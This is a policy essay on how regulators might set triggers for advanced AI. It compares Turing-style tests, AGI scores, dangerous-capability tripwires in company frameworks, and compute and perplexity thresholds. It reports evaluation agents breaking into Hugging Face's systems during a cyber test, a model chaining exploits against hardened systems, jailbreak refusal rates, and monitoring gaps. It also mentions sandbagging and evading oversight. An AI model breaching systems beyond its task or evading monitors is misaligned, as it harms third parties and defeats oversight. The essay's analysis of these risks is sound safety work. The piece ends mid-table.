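Reynolds's sample weights raise GPT-5's total from 57 to about 64. This is odd, since one of his objections to equal weights is that a system with no long-term memory can still score well. His sample weights make memory storage count for less than equal weights do, so GPT-5 loses less for scoring zero on it.

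In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) gets a much lower figure from nearly the same scores. He argues that an ordinary average lets strength in one domain hide failure in another. He therefore raises each domain score to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p falls, weak domains pull the result down further. His final measure averages the results for p between −1 and 1, with a tiny positive number in place of any zero. On this measure, GPT-5 scores 24 per cent and GPT-4 scores 7 per cent.

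GPT-5 scores 57, 64 or 24 depending on how the testers combine the marks. A law that required an audit at 60 would apply to GPT-5 only if the testers used the sample weights, which give 64. The published total of 57 is also slightly uncertain, since Fourati gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes the psychological theory behind the tests, which was not developed to judge AI, from later decisions about how to adapt the tests, weight them and certify a result. Because those decisions are discretionary, the paper argues that they should be disclosed. It leaves open whether a test item measures the same property in a machine as in a person.

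A legislature could settle most of this by writing the weights and the formula into the law. But Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave the test questions open. They describe tasks, invite anyone to grade a system using the best tests available at the time, and accept that graders may reach different scores. This keeps the score from going out of date, but it also means that a developer and a regulator could honestly score the same system on opposite sides of the threshold. A law would need to name the grader and specify how the grader chooses the questions. It should also set dates for review so that mistakes in the protocol can be corrected.

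As of August 2026, the project page from Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, not for newer models.

### How close existing proposals come to a trigger

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now leads Microsoft's AI division, dislikes the original Turing test because he thinks it reveals nothing about what a system can do or understand (Fortune, 2023). In his "modern Turing test", an AI agent gets $100,000 and must turn it into $1 million. Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* describes some of the steps: the agent researches an online business opportunity, draws up plans for a product and finds a manufacturer. Suleyman wants to detect "artificial capable intelligence", meaning programs that can set goals and complete complex tasks with little human help. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* reports his 2023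 prediction that AI would be creating and selling products autonomously within two years. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he was still calling this the next big milestone and said that the agent must make the money legally.

Suleyman has also said that a pause would likely be needed before such a system went live. That is a partial response, but a law would have to add who orders the pause, how long it lasts and what ends it. To set the threshold, the law would also have to state what capable entrepreneurs achieve with the same sum. Hackaday objects that most people would fail the test, so without that figure it doesn't really compare machines with people.

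An agent could also pass by luck. If it staked its $100,000 on a single fair bet at nine to one, it would have a one in ten chance of reaching $1 million. If ten copies each placed a separate bet like this with their own $100,000, the chance of at least one pass would be about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). And because the test requires the money to be made "legally", an agent that made its million by fraud would fail, though a regulator would surely want to know about it.

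The proposal in *From Checklists to Clusters* is much closer to a complete trigger. Reynolds wants a system to reach a weighted score and also to show that its abilities last. He measures this with three indices, each running from 0 to 1:

- Profile stability: whether the system keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses when testers retest it after a delay, rephrase the questions or take away its tools.
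- Durable learning: how much of what the testers teach it survives in fresh sessions after 24 hours, 72 hours and a week.
- Error decay: whether it makes fewer mistakes over repeated attempts, typically five.

Overall stability is the cube root of the three indices multiplied together, so one very low index pulls the whole figure down. The proposal then sets three tiers.

| Tier | Weighted score | Overall stability | Further condition | Response |
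|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Above 60% | Above 0.75 | None | Quarterly assessments and transparency reports |
| B | Above 75% | Above 0.85 | Durable learning above 0.7 at 72 hours | Independent safety audits, outside attempts to find flaws, and publication of results |
| C | Above 90% | Above 0.9 | Each index above a threshold calibrated to people | Deployment restrictions, alignment testing and a study of effects on society |

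Reynolds calls the figures illustrative and wants regulators to set the actual ones after collecting results from many models. He also leaves open who would determine that a system had crossed a tier.

The stability conditions make sense as part of a definition of general intelligence, but they could be dangerous in a safety rule, because a model that can't form long-term memories could still be an expert hacker. Suppose a model scores 1 for profile stability and for error decay, but only 0.2 for durable learning. Its overall stability is the cube root of 0.2, or about 0.58, which is too low even for Tier A. With the sample weights, a model that could store no long-term memories might score as high as 93 per cent and still trigger no regulatory obligations. GPT-5's weighted score of 64 is high enough for Tier A, but its zero for memory storage suggests that it would fail the stability condition.

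Reynolds also wants testers to score systems with their tools weakened or removed, so that a model that gets 90 per cent with outside help and 45 per cent without it receives a score of 45 per cent. This prevents a developer from exaggerating how intelligent its model is. But a criminal would use the model with all its tools, so a safety trigger should also test it that way.

The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes the strongest response but gives the least detail about testing. It would require states to ban the development and use of human-level AI, defined as AI that performs at human level on "a wide variety of intellectual tasks". It does not specify how many tasks make a wide variety, which people set the standard or what test would settle a dispute. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, so one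 government could argue that it already qualified while another argued that its weak memory ruled it out. The AGI score could provide a measure, but a ban that applied only at 100 would permit a system that scored 99.

Banning the development of human-level AI is also difficult in practice, because testers can identify it only once a developer has built it. The draft gets around this by limiting training compute. Those limits would restrict developers more than the ban itself would, so the ban is closer to a statement of purpose than to a test-based trigger.

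### An illustrative staged scheme

No one appears to have proposed a complete trigger that compares machines with people. The scheme below only illustrates what one might look like. An independent body would run all the tests, using the best prompts and tools it could find for each model.

| Test | Threshold | Duty | What it would detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short lay test: 500 members of the public each chat for 15 minutes with a person and the machine | At least half take the machine for the person | Disclosure: the system must identify itself as AI, and the developer must report the result | A system that could pose as a stranger in scams or fake public comments | Skills that don't come up in small talk, and models trained to admit that they are AI |
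| Long expert test: 100 specialists in AI's weaknesses each question a person and the machine for two hours | At least half take the machine for the person | Independent audit | Deception that holds up against alert, informed questioning | Abilities that the machine hides in order to seem human, and anything it can do only outside a conversation |
| Multi-day work test: the machine and skilled professionals each do 40 three-day jobs from many occupations | Graders who don't know who did the work rate the machine's as equal or better in at least half the jobs | A licence before release | A system that could replace skilled staff on long projects, including harmful ones | Dangerous skills that none of the 40 jobs requires, and help that makes a novice more dangerous |

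The disclosure duty would probably already apply to some models, since judges in Jones and Bergen's experiments identified some models given a persona prompt as the human more than half the time. This should not cause much alarm, because requiring a machine to identify itself is proportionate if it passes for human in casual chat.

Giving the harder tests only to systems that pass the easier ones would save money. The researchers Philip Johnson-Laird and Marco Ragni have suggested a test in which a program must pass each step to reach the next, according to Communications of the ACM. Testers first check whether the program rejects an inference that people would reject, then ask it to explain its reasoning, and finally look in its source code for components that simulate human thinking. This approach is sensible if the aim is to find out whether a program thinks like a person.

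A safety rule that required models to pass the short chat before taking the work test would be a serious mistake. A coding agent that writes like a machine would fail the chat and never reach the work test, where its abilities would show. Every powerful model should therefore take the work test, regardless of how it does in the conversations. A specialised program for designing proteins might still fail all three tests, and only a trigger aimed at that ability would catch it.

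The work test would also be the most expensive. If professionals did forty jobs of three days each for comparison, that would take 120 days of their labour, not counting grading. A machine that truly matched them half the time could still easily score anywhere from 35 to 65 per cent by chance. Using four times as many jobs would halve that margin to about eight points either way, but would cost four times as much.

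### Are people the wrong yardstick?

A group of researchers led by José Hernández-Orallo rejects likeness to humans as the standard altogether. Their article *The next Turing tests*, which appeared in Science in August 2026, argues that although researchers largely gave up the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, its focus on human-like intelligence still shapes debate about AGI and superintelligence. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from a Cambridge research centre to which one of the authors belongs, sets out three standpoints that they would use in its place:

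- Diversity: whether a system has the right mix of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role. There is then no single ladder with people on one rung and superhuman machines above them.
- Partnership: whether working with AI makes people more capable over time, or leaves them dependent on it and less skilled.
- Systemicity: whether a use of AI is good for society as a whole, including people other than the user.

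Some of the thinking behind the article was presented at the 2025 Cambridge conference, and King's E-Lab lists three of the article's authors as organisers. Another author, Tom Griffiths, told the conference that models have jagged abilities, partly because they do better on the kinds of task common in their training data. *From Imitation to Insight*, by Villegas Moreno, Calcagno and Broestl, reports proposals to measure how a system reaches its answers, how efficiently it learns in unfamiliar surroundings, whether it grasps cause and effect, and what its social effects and energy use are. Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, had already argued for moving beyond human judges too.

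Jagged abilities are a serious problem for any trigger that uses a single score. A system may be far better than people at one thing and very bad at another, so there may be no moment at which it reaches human level. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this, since they warn that their total score can mislead and recommend publishing the full profile of domain scores.

*Passed the Turing Test* (2024) argues that without an accepted definition of human intelligence, people will end up judging machines by the tasks they can perform. This argument supports testing performance, but it doesn't explain why the standard should be human performance.

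A better reply is that a trigger has a narrower purpose than a measure of progress. A regulator has to decide whether a particular model needs an audit, often before the model is released. A threshold based on the partnership standpoint could, for example, require an audit if people did worse without the model after using it for six months. But the regulator would have to wait six months for the result, whereas a test held before release gives one sooner.

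The reply is strongest where the danger comes from AI's likeness to humans. A scammer's chatbot does more damage the more human it seems, so regulators should measure how human it seems. Using the Turing test as a trigger would also change the incentives that worry the critics, because it would impose duties on developers who imitate people rather than reward them for it, as the test does when used as a benchmark. Villegas Moreno and colleagues point out that developers choose to give AI a human-like manner. If a company made its chatbot sound more like a machine to escape a disclosure duty, its customers would benefit.

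The critics have the stronger argument on audits and licences. The risk depends on whether skilled work gets done, and a machine might do it in a way that no person would. A regulator could still use professionals to set the pass mark in a work test, because their results show what competent work looks like. The licensing rule could then name the jobs and the standard of work without having to call any system "human-level".

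## The case for thresholds on specific dangerous capabilities

People who favour thresholds on dangerous capabilities would leave most jobs out of the rules and name only the tasks that could let someone cause a disaster, such as making a pathogen or shutting down a power grid. A model that is bad at conversation and accounting might still be able to coach a novice through making a nerve agent. Supporters therefore think rules should depend on the damage a model can help people do, rather than how human it seems.

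In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio and 24 co-authors called on governments to adopt policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones, so that strict requirements arrive quickly if progress is fast and relax if it slows. Someone who expects dangerous AI in two years and someone who expects it in thirty can both support such a policy if they agree on the milestones, because most of the policy's costs arise only when a model reaches one.

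### What makes a good tripwire

Karnofsky took up that problem in December 2024. He calls the milestones tripwires: capabilities that could pose catastrophic risks and would therefore trigger strong and possibly costly safeguards. Each one supplies the "if" in an if-then commitment, and the developer promises to delay release or further development if the safeguards aren't ready. Companies had already published some thresholds, but with little explanation of how they had chosen them. Karnofsky proposes five criteria:

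1. There is a plausible threat model, meaning an account of how the capability would add to the risks that society already faces.
2. Reducing the risk to a low level could be difficult.
3. Without safeguards, there is a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
4. The description is clear enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that someone could in principle run within about a year.
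5. The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The second criterion is needed because a developer can apply a cheap and quick fix now, without waiting for a tripwire. Tripwires are for safeguards that take a long time to prepare. Karnofsky's examples are making a model refuse dangerous requests reliably, protecting its weights from determined thieves, and detecting a model that seeks power against its developer's wishes. A developer that promises to have such safeguards in place needs to start work on them before a model reaches the tripwire.

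Karnofsky lists six tripwires. The first is the ability to match a human expert in advising someone with a college education but no relevant expertise, so that this person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He points to estimates that COVID-19 cost the world economy trillions of dollars. The second is the ability to raise a moderately resourced state weapons programme to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts.

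Two more capabilities concern cyberattacks. A model could bring a middling state's hackers up to the standard of the leading intelligence services, or it could greatly speed up the discovery of valuable software flaws. Karnofsky thinks the case for these is probably weaker than for some of the others. The NotPetya attack of 2017 caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, far less than a pandemic, and defenders can also use a model to find and fix flaws.

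The persuasion tripwire is a dramatic fall in the cost of changing people's minds, measured for example in dollars per vote changed. It is unclear whether restriction is the right response. If reputable companies forbid political persuasion, the people who gain most may be those willing to steal a model or evade its rules, so Karnofsky allows that the best response might sometimes be to let everyone use AI for persuasion.

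The last tripwire is AI that can do all the work of a leading company's main research teams for about the same cost. Such teams probably had no more than a few hundred people each, and Karnofsky estimates that the AI could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands. Progress might then be so fast that a model would cross the other tripwires before anyone had prepared for them.

Karnofsky presents all this as a sketch. None of the threat models behind it had yet appeared in a detailed public report, and he expected further analysis to remove some tripwires and add others. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her, so he would gain or lose from the rules he is helping to design.

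### How a developer assesses a threshold

A developer starts with the threat model, which determines what is worth testing. To carry out a biological attack, a person would have to choose a pathogen, obtain materials, grow the pathogen and release it. If most would-be attackers fail at the laboratory work, testers learn little by showing that a model can help them obtain materials. The risk also depends on conditions outside AI. Karnofsky notes that tight controls on key materials and on DNA synthesis might make an otherwise alarming model less dangerous.

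Cheap screening tests come next. These are often sets of questions or coding problems that a computer can mark. The best ones test an ability that a model must have to pass the limit eval. If a model tries and fails to answer basic questions about growing a pathogen, it can't coach a novice through the process. A model that does well needs harder tests.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's model Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks on known software flaws. A perfect score can't show how much further a model's ability extends, and OpenAI was also concerned that the test material might have leaked into Astra's training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On this test, Astra did much better than its predecessor,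 GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unreported flaws.

In expert red-teaming, specialists direct a model at realistic targets to find out how much damage it can do. Astra built a chain of exploits for a browser hardened against attack, which could run commands on a computer once the browser opened a malicious file. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine. These results are much better evidence than a benchmark score because the threshold describes breaking into well-defended systems.

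If the danger is that a model could help a person do harm, testers need an uplift study. For the first of Karnofsky's tripwires, novices with the model and a control group with only ordinary resources, such as search engines, would attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of making a weapon but use a harmless substitute. For the state-programme tripwire, participants would need some expertise already, and the tasks would normally require a top specialist. Karnofsky cites a nuclear precedent, the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a bomb without classified information.

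Someone then has to decide whether the results meet the threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leadership can accept or reject. One way to cross OpenAI's highest cyber threshold is to develop exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The post describes expert-led work on one browser and one operating system, so the decision about Astra required a reasonable inference that it could do the same to many other systems unaided.

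The final step is to test the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, and an attacker can try many times. OpenAI therefore added monitoring that can stop suspicious activity, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber features. A model can cross a threshold and still go on sale if the developer judges that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

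### The thresholds now in use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
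| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Develops working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

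The fixed date in the biological threshold is useful. Anthropic's early policy measured added risk against what people could already find at the time. If that includes last year's models, each new model may add only a little, and a series of small steps could make novices far more dangerous without any one model crossing the threshold. Comparing every model with what was available in 2021 prevents this, though it gets harder each year to find a control group whose search engines and software contain no AI.

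Google DeepMind's thresholds, called critical capability levels, mark the point at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that the company must review a safety case before publicly launching a model that reaches a relevant level. A safety case is a detailed argument that the developer has reduced the risks to a manageable level. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, the company also requires this review before large-scale internal use, because such a model could be dangerous even if it is never released. In April 2026 the company added tracked capability levels in some areas, meant to identify less extreme risks earlier.

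Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, tied each capability level to a set of safeguards and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Two of its current thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known kinds of weapon, and CB-2 covers help with new and potentially much more destructive ones. A third applies when AI causes a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also has sections on regular risk reports and outside review of them.

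OpenAI and Anthropic would respond to faster AI research at different points. If AI made research three times as fast for a year, it would cross Anthropic's threshold but would not meet the speed test in OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires a fivefold acceleration. OpenAI's speed test also might not be met until very late. At five times the 2024 pace, four months of research would produce 20 months' worth of progress before the company could be sure that the acceleration had lasted. OpenAI calls the test a lagging indicator for this reason and pairs it with a leading one, the arrival of a superhuman research scientist.

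Attributing a doubling to AI is also difficult. A company that hired more researchers and bought twice as many chips might progress faster even if its models contributed little. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering, and that a model with a high score may not make a real research team more productive. They also suggest tracking other measures, including how researchers spend their time, the share of the budget spent on capital such as computing equipment, and how well people do research tasks with and without AI in randomised trials. No single measure is reliable, but an acceleration that showed up in all of them would be hard to dismiss.

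The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives such thresholds some legal weight. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most advanced models, signatories must write a safety framework and assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also define measurable risk tiers based at least partly on capabilities. They then decide whether each model's risk is acceptable and report to the EU's AI Office. Because developers define the tiers themselves, two companies can both comply with quite different thresholds. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Code and California's AI law.

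### How these evaluations differ from Turing-style tests

| | Turing-style test | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How human a machine seems to its judges | Whether a model can do, or help someone do, a specified harmful thing |
| Role of people | Judges and human candidates | Experts who probe the model, participants who attempt tasks with and without it, and officials who weigh the results |
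| Cost | Low for short online chats, high for long interviews with experts | Low for automated questions, high for laboratory studies and expert attacks |
| Clarity of the result | High if the pass rule is fixed in advance | Often low, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence |
| Link to a response | Weak, except for duties such as disclosure | Strong, because the threat model indicates which safeguards would help |

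The main advantage of dangerous-capability evaluations is that their results help show which safeguards a model needs. If novices do much better at weapons-related tasks with a model's help, the developer knows that it must stop the model from giving that help and stop thieves from copying its weights. If a model passes for human, a regulator has good reason to require disclosure but learns little about what other safeguards are needed. Turing-style results are easier to understand, however. A voter can understand that half the judges took a machine for a person, but would struggle to check a committee's finding that a model provides "meaningful counterfactual assistance".

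Like Turing-style tests, many thresholds on dangerous capabilities compare models with people. Karnofsky's first tripwire compares a model with an expert adviser, and OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement compares it with a mid-career engineer. Karnofsky deliberately uses mostly comparisons with experts to keep his list from becoming too speculative. Uplift studies are also human-comparison tests.

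Much of the disagreement is about which people to compare a model with and on what tasks. A general test compares a model with ordinary adults or skilled professionals across many tasks, while a dangerous-capability evaluation might compare it only with a weapons specialist.

Matching people isn't always the right standard, though. Karnofsky's tripwire for finding software flaws is meant to catch models that far exceed what any person can do. He suggests giving vulnerability researchers early access to a model and measuring how much faster they find and exploit flaws. A test of whether a model is as good as a human expert would give the same result for a model that found ten serious flaws a year and one that found ten thousand.

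### Dangers missing from the list

Karnofsky names several dangers that his six tripwires leave out, such as specialised tools for designing biological molecules, advice on a terrorist's overall strategy, and automated research in robotics or surveillance. He also leaves out general abilities like coordinating with other AIs and evading oversight, which could contribute to many kinds of harm.

OpenAI deliberately excludes some dangers by tracking a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, testers can measure it, and the harm would be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The bill that Anthropic has proposed sets a far lower threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. Harm that builds up slowly, or that nobody yet knows how to measure, may not meet OpenAI's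 criteria, however serious it becomes.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, for example, moved persuasion out of the framework. The company deals with it instead through rules on model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. An earlier version of the framework had set a Critical threshold for content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi was not at all convinced by OpenAI's argument for the change. He accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but not that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility.

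Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite of OpenAI and added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. OpenAI has a point that society can often respond to propaganda over time, whereas it can't recall a released pathogen. But that is a reason to respond more mildly to persuasive models, not to drop the threshold. Without a threshold, OpenAI's framework doesn't require the company to act if a test shows that a model is extraordinarily persuasive. The EU Code requires its signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, but it lets them define the risk tiers themselves.

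Defenders of lists reasonably answer that developers can revise them. OpenAI keeps a second set of "research categories" for dangers that it doesn't yet know how to measure or that might undermine its safeguards. These include autonomous replication and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A list that covered every conceivable danger would also set off many false alarms. Karnofsky thinks that a model's ability to do AI research may give early warning of research ability in other fields, so one tripwire can partly cover several dangers. Revision still depends on someone noticing a new danger before it does serious harm.

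Safeguards can also fail to stop a danger that is on the list. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been treating its models as High in cybersecurity since February, so it had already recognized the capability. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and major training runs, and had not covered every other run in which models used tools. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. A good threshold is therefore enough only if the safeguards it triggers apply everywhere the model runs, including in tests.

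### Loosely worded thresholds

Many thresholds depend on words that two honest testers could interpret differently. Suppose that 2 per cent of novices complete a weapons-related task without a model and 6 per cent complete it with one. The model has tripled their chance of success, but 94 per cent still fail. One company could call this meaningful assistance and another could call it negligible. Testers could also disagree about which targets are "reasonably hardened" and how many critical systems count as "many".

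The required response can be just as vague. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework doesn't commit OpenAI to a stated level of assurance that its safeguards work, which makes it a weak commitment. For Critical capabilities, the framework listed no safeguards and required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified some. OpenAI was still strengthening its protections when Astra neared the threshold, and it delayed parts of the model's development while it did so. Delaying was better than carrying on regardless, but an if-then commitment is meant to ensure that difficult safeguards are prepared before a model needs them.

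Karnofsky proposes the limit eval as a remedy for vague terms such as "meaningful". A rule could specify the hardest practicable test and the result that would trigger a response. For example, a law might set out the laboratory task, the participants' education, the time they have and the required increase in success. Karnofsky offers illustrative figures for some of his tripwires and expects each developer or government to adjust them to the risk it will accept.

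Such precision has a drawback. If a legislature had fixed ExploitBench as its cyber test, regulators would have been unable to distinguish Astra, which got a perfect score, from a much stronger model. OpenAI could move to a newer, harder test because its threshold describes a capability and doesn't name a benchmark. A sensible law would also describe the capability, let an independent body choose the current test, and require that body to publish the pass mark before any model is tested.

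### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Developers often act before they have shown that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI first tightened its controls on Astra because it could not "rule out" Critical capabilities, according to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It concluded only after further tests that Astra had reached the threshold. Critics can fairly object that such a trigger depends on the testers' uncertainty as well as on the model, so a harmless model may set it off.

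An uplift study can be too small to show whether a model is dangerous. Suppose that 50 novices attempt a task with a model's help and 8 succeed, while 3 of another 50 succeed without it. The difference is 10 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −2 to +22 points. The model might be useless to novices, or it might make them several times more likely to succeed. A larger study would give a clearer answer but could take months, and the developer has to decide in the meantime whether to release the model.

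If a model does well on the hardest tests anyone can practically run, there is no further way to check whether it would be dangerous in the real world. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that it would be, and act accordingly. This caution makes most sense when missing a dangerous model would be catastrophic and a false alarm would only delay a product. But false alarms can do other harm. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of people defending computer systems against attack.

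A "cannot rule out" standard also gives developers a reason to fund better studies, because their duties stay in place until testers have ruled the danger out. Under a rule that applies only once testers have proved that a model is dangerous, a developer can delay its duties by running small, inconclusive studies. But testers can never prove completely that a capability is absent, so a strict "cannot rule out" standard would cover almost every advanced model. A law would need to state how much evidence is enough, for example that the top of the confidence interval must be below five percentage points. In the invented study it is 22, so the safeguards would have to stay in place until a larger study brought it below five.

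## The case for compute, perplexity and other general measures

An uplift study can't begin until there is a model to test, and may then take months. People who favour general measures want a trigger based on a number that a developer knows early, ideally before training ends, and that rivals and regulators can check without relying on the developer's judgment. Like a broad comparison with people, such a trigger also doesn't require a list of dangers.

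The drawback is that a general measure has only a loose connection with any particular harm. How loose depends on the measure.

### Counting operations

Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, so it is available earlier than the other measures. A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, then by six. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models in Jones and Bergen's experiments, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

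An outsider, such as a rival, who knows how many chips a data centre holds and how long they ran can roughly check whether a declared compute figure is plausible, without seeing the model. For example, if 16,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for 60 days, they perform about 3.3 × 10^25 operations in total.

LLaMa-3.1-405B was trained with more than 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold. Under the AI Act, a model above that threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models that used less compute. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, so it would not cover LLaMa-3.1-405B. The California threshold includes compute used for later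 fine-tuning, and some of the Act's duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Lawmakers in New York and Illinois have also used training compute to define which models their rules cover.

The main weakness of these thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to train better models with less compute. In October 2026 Mustafa Suleyman told Microsoft employees that the company had a stronger base model than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had used a quarter of the compute, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 using less compute*. (A base model is the result of pre-training, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) Suleyman was relying on private comparisons, so the claim needs independent confirmation. If he is right, and OpenAI used, say, 2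 × 10^26 operations and Microsoft 5 × 10^25, California's law would cover the weaker model and miss the stronger one.

Legislators could lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, but it would then cover more and more small developers. Compute thresholds also miss improvements that come after training, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

Experts are divided over how much weight compute should carry. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements. Some respondents liked compute thresholds because they are easy to measure and outsiders can verify them, while others feared that developers could game them and that they would soon stop working. Respondents widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable.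 They also generally wanted different thresholds for different purposes, such as deciding whether a system needs further scrutiny or whether development should pause. Schuett and colleagues didn't ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool at all, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are suitable.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), which a group of academics wrote at the governor's request, reached a similar conclusion. It compares thresholds based on the developer, the cost of training, the model's abilities and its effects on the world. It judges each by how early it can be determined, how easy it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on all three criteria, but the report recommends combining it with other measures for most purposes. California's law does this to some extent by adding a revenue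 test, although revenue is a better guide to whether a company can afford to comply than to whether its model is dangerous.

### Two treaties built on compute

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would use a compute threshold only to determine which models must be audited. The audits would cover the model, the developer's information security and how the company is run. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

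The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, would limit training directly. Its researchers' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Training LLaMa-3.1-405B took about 38 times the compute this ban would allow. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. The agreement would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence, including work on more efficient training, which would let developers build stronger models within the same limit.

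The survey's respondents would probably be more comfortable with the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, because MIRI's agreement comes close to treating compute alone as proof of unacceptable risk. A false alarm under MIRI's agreement would also be more serious than an unnecessary audit, since nobody could build a model above its limit, even a harmless one.

The choice depends mainly on how much one trusts the auditors. Banning both dangerous and safe models is wasteful if auditors can reliably tell them apart. If they can't, they may approve a dangerous model under the conditional treaty, whereas a low limit on compute at least doesn't require anyone to recognise the danger. MIRI's limit would also apply before training, while an audit of a finished model can only find a danger after the developer has created it.

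### What perplexity measures

Perplexity is a later measure than compute but is closer to what a model has learned. To calculate it, testers run a model through text that it didn't see in training. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the testers record the probability it gave to the one that did. They take the natural logarithm of each of these probabilities, average them and reverse the sign. The result is the model's loss, or log-perplexity, and perplexity is the exponential of it:

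perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens in a text. The average loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of 7.4, and a loss of 1.9 gives 6.7. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1, but no model could achieve that on ordinary text, because people don't write predictably enough.

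In his essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* of 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that the industry use this measure to set limits on AI development. He also published OpenAI's own scores, which the company measures on its internal codebase. The table lists the scores that Pachocki links to particular abilities, with the perplexities they imply.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | Abilities that Pachocki links to it |
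|---|---|---|---|
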